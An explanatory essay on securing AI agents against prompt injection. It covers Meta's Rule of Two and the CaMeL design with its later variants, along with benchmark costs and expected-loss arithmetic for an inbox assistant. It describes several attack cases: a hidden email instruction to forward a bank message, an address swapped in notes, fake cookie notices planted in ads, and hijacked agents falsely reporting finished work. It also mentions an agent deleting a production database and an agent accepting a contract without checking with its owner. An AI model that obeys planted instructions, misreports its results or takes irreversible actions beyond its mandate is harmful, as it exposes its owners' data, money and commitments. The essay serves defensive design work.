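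Restoring a snapshot cannot undo an email that has reached someone else's inbox, a leaked document, a false tip to the police or a contract that the other side has accepted. At best, a harness can delay such actions. Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes gives the owner time to cancel one, but it slows replies and does not help if the owner is asleep.

### The Rule of Two

Some designs accept that an attacker may fool the model and try to limit what the attacker gains. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that in any one session an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

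- It processes material from untrusted sources.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that an attacker wants to use to steal a user's emails. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work in a test mailbox with nothing worth stealing, or need a person to check any draft to an untrusted recipient. Each limit prevents the theft even if the model would follow an instruction planted in an email.

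Each version also has a drawback. An assistant that ignores unknown senders can't answer a new customer, and one confined to a test mailbox can't tidy the real one. Checking drafts takes the owner's time. Meta allows an agent to have all three properties under supervision, but this again relies on people who may approve actions without reading them. Changing an agent's permissions partway through a job can sometimes avoid these trade-offs. For example, the agent could search the web with no access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's files.

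The rule covers only the worst effects of injection, and Meta says that it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. One of Meta's approved designs is an internal coding agent that can change live systems but reads only trusted material. Such an agent could still delete a production database without being attacked, as PocketOS's agent did.

### The inbox under CaMeL

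*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, a system that lets an agent read untrusted text, use private data and send messages, but fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes CaMeL's three parts. The planner, a language model, writes a short program from the user's request. The reader, a language model without tools, extracts information from untrusted text. The interpreter, ordinary software, runs the program and tracks where every piece of data came from.

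Suppose that the owner asks CaMeL to "tidy my inbox and deal with anything urgent". The planner gets that sentence and a description of the tools, but no emails. It might write:

```
for email in list_inbox():
    kind = read(email, "newsletter, urgent or other?")
    if kind == "newsletter":
        archive(email)
    if kind == "urgent":
        reply = read(email, "draft a reply")
        send(to=email.sender, text=reply)
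```

The interpreter then runs the program:

1. It lists the inbox and tags each email with its source and with who is allowed to see it.
2. It passes each email to the reader, which has to answer with one of three words. The answer inherits the email's tags, because the sender may have influenced it.
3. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the tags. In this example, archiving is always allowed. Sending is allowed only to addresses that the owner trusts, and otherwise the interpreter asks the owner.

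Suppose that one newsletter contains the hidden instruction from earlier, to forward the bank's latest message to an outside address. The reader may treat the instruction as genuine, but it can only return a word. The program has no line that forwards the bank's messages, and nothing in an email can add one. The most the attacker can do is make the reader return "urgent", so that the program drafts a reply to the newsletter's sender. The interpreter then prompts the owner, because the sender's address isn't trusted.

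The tags are necessary because separating the two models isn't enough. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains that Willison's 2023 design had a planner and a reader but no tags. If a user asked that design to find Bob's address in some notes and send him a document, an attacker who could edit the notes could substitute another address. The plan would be intact, but the document would go to the attacker. In CaMeL, the address carries a tag showing that it came from the notes, so the policy can stop the message.

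CaMeL offers much less protection with the contract in the same inbox. The supplier who wants an answer by 5 is a trusted contact, so the interpreter sends the reply, even if the reader has drafted an acceptance. No attacker is involved, and CaMeL is only carrying out the planner's guess that "deal with" meant "answer". A good human assistant would probably look up the terms in an earlier email or check with the owner. The planner couldn't include the right steps because it wrote the program before the message had been read.

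Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. If the policies are too strict, the owner gets constant approval requests and may stop reading them.

### What CaMeL costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested multi-agent systems on multistep professional tasks. Using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the planner committed to a program before reading the data, and the program lacked a step that turned out to be necessary.

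On a separate test with planted instructions, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. Two older models account for nearly all of that improvement. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 1.5 percent of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the test used a fixed set of attacks and that stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model. CaMeL's advantage is hard to see on such a test because its main benefit is that rewording an attack doesn't help the attacker change the plan.

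The remaining 0.2 percent came from instructions passed between agents. When one CaMeL agent included a web page's text in its instruction to another, the second agent treated the whole instruction as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. No attack then succeeded, but the success rate on the professional tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

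Other versions deal with different weaknesses. *CaMeLoT* checks the whole program against rules before running any of it, so that a violation isn't discovered after an hour of work. For example, a security team can require that no plan ever disconnects a machine without approval. If a plan could break the rule, the checker finds a sequence of steps that would break it and sends that sequence to the planner, so the planner can repair the plan. The check has to consider loops that may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes tiers of risk, so that the strictest checks need not apply to every action.

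Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with branches for everything that might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the isolation, the protected version succeeded on 28 percent in a single attempt and on 57 percent at least once in five attempts. It used 1.88 times as many tokens.

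The attackers in this study could still choose which branch of the plan the agent followed. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. The plan already included closing cookie notices, so the attack needed no new instruction. A second model that checked the screen didn't reliably help, because it could catch the fake notices only by also rejecting many real ones.

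### Plans that have to change

The losses are much larger when nobody can plan the task in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these defences, require an agent to change its plan. They built 60 tasks that all require it. For example, an agent might have to follow a shopping site's instruction to log in first, even though the instruction comes from a web page. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 52 to 60 percent of the 60 tasks without a defence and none with CaMeL.

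Li and colleagues designed the benchmark around this weakness, so the zero doesn't show how CaMeL would perform in ordinary work. They also told agents not to ask the user for confirmation. In real use, a CaMeL agent could report that the contract needs an answer and ask the owner what to do. The owner's reply would be a new trusted request, and the planner could write a new program for it, but each change of plan would interrupt the owner.

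Another option is to call the planner again after every step. Foerster and colleagues tested Fides, a design that asks the planner for one action at a time and hides tool results from it. Fides completed about as many tasks as their version of CaMeL but used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, because the planner processed the whole history again at each step.

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution for systems in which a planner assigns subtasks to several agents. When a subtask fails, the agent must choose a reason from a fixed list, because a hijacked agent could use an explanation in its own words to give orders. The planner receives only that reason, picks from a fixed set of repairs, and may change only the unfinished part of the plan. Software then checks the new plan against the user's policies.

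In tests built around replanning, Kaer blocked 92.3 percent of attacks with GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.0 percent with GPT-5.6 Terra, compared with 35.0 and 47.8 percent for an unprotected system. Kaer also completed more ordinary tasks than ControlValve, an earlier defence that sets the permitted steps in advance (64.3 compared with 54.3 percent with Sol, and 65.7 compared with 34.3 percent with Terra). But a fixed list can't describe every problem. It could include "I lack a tool for this" but not "the supplier has changed clause 7". Most of the attacks that still worked came through results that an agent falsely reported as finished work. Adding a model to check each result raised the share of attacks blocked to 96.8 percent with both Sol and Terra.

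### Fast, smart and secure

Schneier and Raghavan suggested in an essay on Schneier on Security that an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. Their example of a fast and secure agent is one at a drive-through that would handle food orders and pass everything else to a manager, so it wouldn't be smart in the sense of coping with whatever comes up.

Several of the designs above gain security by limiting what the agent can do. A sandbox without internet access is secure because it rules out many tasks. CaMeL cannot do tasks that need a new plan, and Fides regains some flexibility by using far more computation. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who say their designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. No design here guarantees protection against every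 injection while keeping the freedom of an ordinary agent.

If "secure" means a lower expected loss, the claim is much weaker. Auto mode was faster than approving each command and better at catching dangerous ones. A snapshot that takes a few milliseconds causes no noticeable delay, and a token without permission to delete disks doesn't hinder an agent that only manages domains. Most agents in use can still be made more secure without giving up something else. The tradeoff can also shrink, since CaMeL reduced the strongest models' scores by about 8 points less than it reduced the average model's. Nine months before the essay, Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) had said that CaMeL seemed "like an important advance".

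Whether a stronger guarantee is worth its cost depends on how often attacks would otherwise succeed and how much a hijacking would cost. The invented agent from earlier reads 100 outside documents a day, and one in 10,000 of them contains a competent attack. If the agent does one task a day, worth $5, and CaMeL would stop every attack but lose 13.4 percent of the tasks, CaMeL costs an average of 67 cents a day. If 0.2 percent of attacks succeed without it, the chance of a hijacking is 0.00002 a day, so CaMeL is worthwhile only if a hijacking costs more than $33,500 on average. If attackers find a disguise that works 95 percent of the time, that threshold falls to about $70. A company that handles payments might want CaMeL in both cases, while somebody sorting newsletters might want it only in the second.

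### The same instruction with full and limited access

Suppose that two owners tell the same agent to "tidy my inbox and deal with anything urgent" every morning. The first gives it full access, so it can archive, delete permanently, and send or forward anything to anyone. The second lets it archive messages, move them to a bin that keeps them for 30 days, and draft replies that the owner has to send. With invented but plausible costs, a single wrong step has these consequences:

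| Wrong step | Full access | Limited access |
|---|---|---|
| Archives a receipt that the owner wanted | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Deletes the only copy of a year's receipts | $400 | $2 to restore them |
| Accepts a contract that the owner would have refused | $5,000 | $5,000 if the owner sends the draft unread, otherwise nothing |
| Forwards the bank's message to a stranger | $2,000 | Nothing, because it can't forward |

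Suppose the model makes the same mistakes with full or limited access. It wrongly archives two messages each morning. It also deletes the receipts on one morning in 1,000, accepts a bad contract on one in 100, and forwards the bank's message on one in 10,000. With full access, the expected loss is $50.80 a morning, nearly all of it from contracts. With limited access, the expected loss is $5.20 a morning if the second owner catches nine out of ten bad drafts.

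The second owner also has to read five drafts, each taking $2 worth of attention, which brings the total to $15.20. This is still much cheaper than full access. But full access would be cheaper on average if the agent improved until it wrongly accepted a contract on fewer than about one morning in 480. An owner might then reasonably remove the limit, saving most of $10 a day in exchange for a rare loss of $5,000.

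A more selective limit remains worthwhile even when the agent makes fewer mistakes. If the owner reads only the one draft a day that commits them to something, and the agent sends the other four by itself, reading costs $2 a day. Full access is then cheaper only if the agent accepts a bad contract less than about once in 3,200 mornings. If the agent chooses which draft to hold for the owner, its misjudgment could let the contract through. A fixed rule that holds every reply to a message with an attachment would be crude, but it wouldn't depend on the agent's judgment.
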